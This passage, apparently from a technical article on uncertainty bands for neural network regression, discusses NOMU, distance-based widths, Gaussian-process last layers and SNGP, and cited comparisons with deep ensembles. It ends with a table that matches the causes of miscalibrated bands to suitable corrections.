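They designed NOMU for scarce data with almost no noise. With noisy outputs, a width of nearly zero at a single training point is wrong, because one noisy measurement doesn't determine the curve's value there. For the solar brightness record, which has 194 training points and slight noise, they raised B to 0.05 and the minimum l to 0.01. They also describe an extension for larger noise, but the version they tested has no noise output.

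NOMU's designers ran the comparative tests described earlier, so independent tests would be more persuasive. Azizi and colleagues, who include Jakob Heiss, list NOMU among the available estimators of model uncertainty, but build their own method on deep ensembles and on models trained on resampled data.

### Widths based on distance from the data

The most direct way to make the width of a deep ensemble's band follow distance from the data is to calculate the width from that distance. The simplest rule makes the half-width proportional to the distance from the nearest training point. This gives a regular band but ignores whether there is data on one side or on both.

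A Gaussian process handles that difference better, but distances between raw inputs mean little for images or car shapes. A common solution is to replace a network's last layer with a Gaussian process that compares learned features, the values in a late hidden layer. The variance formula is the same except that the features h(x) replace x, so the band widens smoothly as an input's features get farther from those of the training data.

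The features now determine which inputs count as close. Suppose the network has learned a curve symmetric about zero and uses the single feature h(x) = x². The centre of the gap is then 0.12 from the nearest training point, and the ends are 0.58 away. With the simple kernel from the first section and a length scale of 0.35, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71 at the centre and 0.98 at the ends, compared with 0.87 and 0.93 for the raw inputs. If the network gave x = 0 the same feature as x = 0.35, the band would close at the centre of the gap.

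Gillis and Trappenberg describe SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which is meant to prevent such collapses by limiting how much each layer can change distances. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes the distance between two inputs by at most half, each layer keeps that distance between 0.5 and 1.5 times its previous value. Over ten layers, though, the distance can end up anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times the original, so the protection can be weak. Preserving raw distances also makes irrelevant inputs count as much as relevant ones, which conflicts with the requirement that the distance be learned.

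Gillis and Trappenberg report that SNGP matches deep ensembles with close to the computation of a single network, though their survey is mainly about classification. They also cite a warning that such uncertainty estimates are sensitive to the network's design and training.

The evidence for distance-based uncertainty in regression is mixed. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* measured how often an unfamiliar car received a higher average uncertainty than a familiar one, where chance gives 50%. For estates, the figure was 88% for the deep ensemble and 68% for the distance-based part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty. For saloons, the figures were 56% and 45%. The distance-based part was also only about a tenth of the Gaussian process's total standard deviation, most of which came from a learned noise output. On wings at unfamiliar angles, however, the distance-based part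 scored 91%, compared with 77% for dropout.

In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles with three single-network methods that need less computation for predicting the forces on atoms. One of the three fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features of the training data and treated inputs in low-density areas as uncertain. The tests included ammonia molecules with much higher energies than the 78 in the training data, and glass under conditions including fracture. The density method did better outside the training data than inside it, but none of the single-network methods consistently beat the ensemble. The density can rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are, but converting it into a half-width requires held-out errors, which usually come from familiar inputs.

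### Which correction suits which cause

Several causes can act at once. Chance is worth ruling out first, because every other check is unreliable when the spread is estimated from only five networks.

| Diagnosed cause | Typical sign | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|
| Too few members | The wider end changes with new seeds | Train more members, preferably 20 or more |
| Wrong overall scale | Error ÷ spread is about the same in every tested region, but not 1 | One calibration factor, conformal if there are enough points |
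| Noise and spread out of balance | The band is too wide in noisy regions and too narrow in sparse ones, or the reverse | Separate factors for the two parts |
| Members agree in a gap | Errors are large and the spread small in a held-out gap | Prior functions with a chosen length scale, or a reward for disagreement |
| Width depends on the origin | Shifting all the inputs changes the band | Centre the inputs, or use a kernel that depends only on distance |
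| Band stays open at noise-free training points | Members miss those points | Train for longer, or use a Gaussian process or NOMU |
| All members share an error | Predictions in a held-out region are wrong in the same direction | Measure there, or build in knowledge of the curve |
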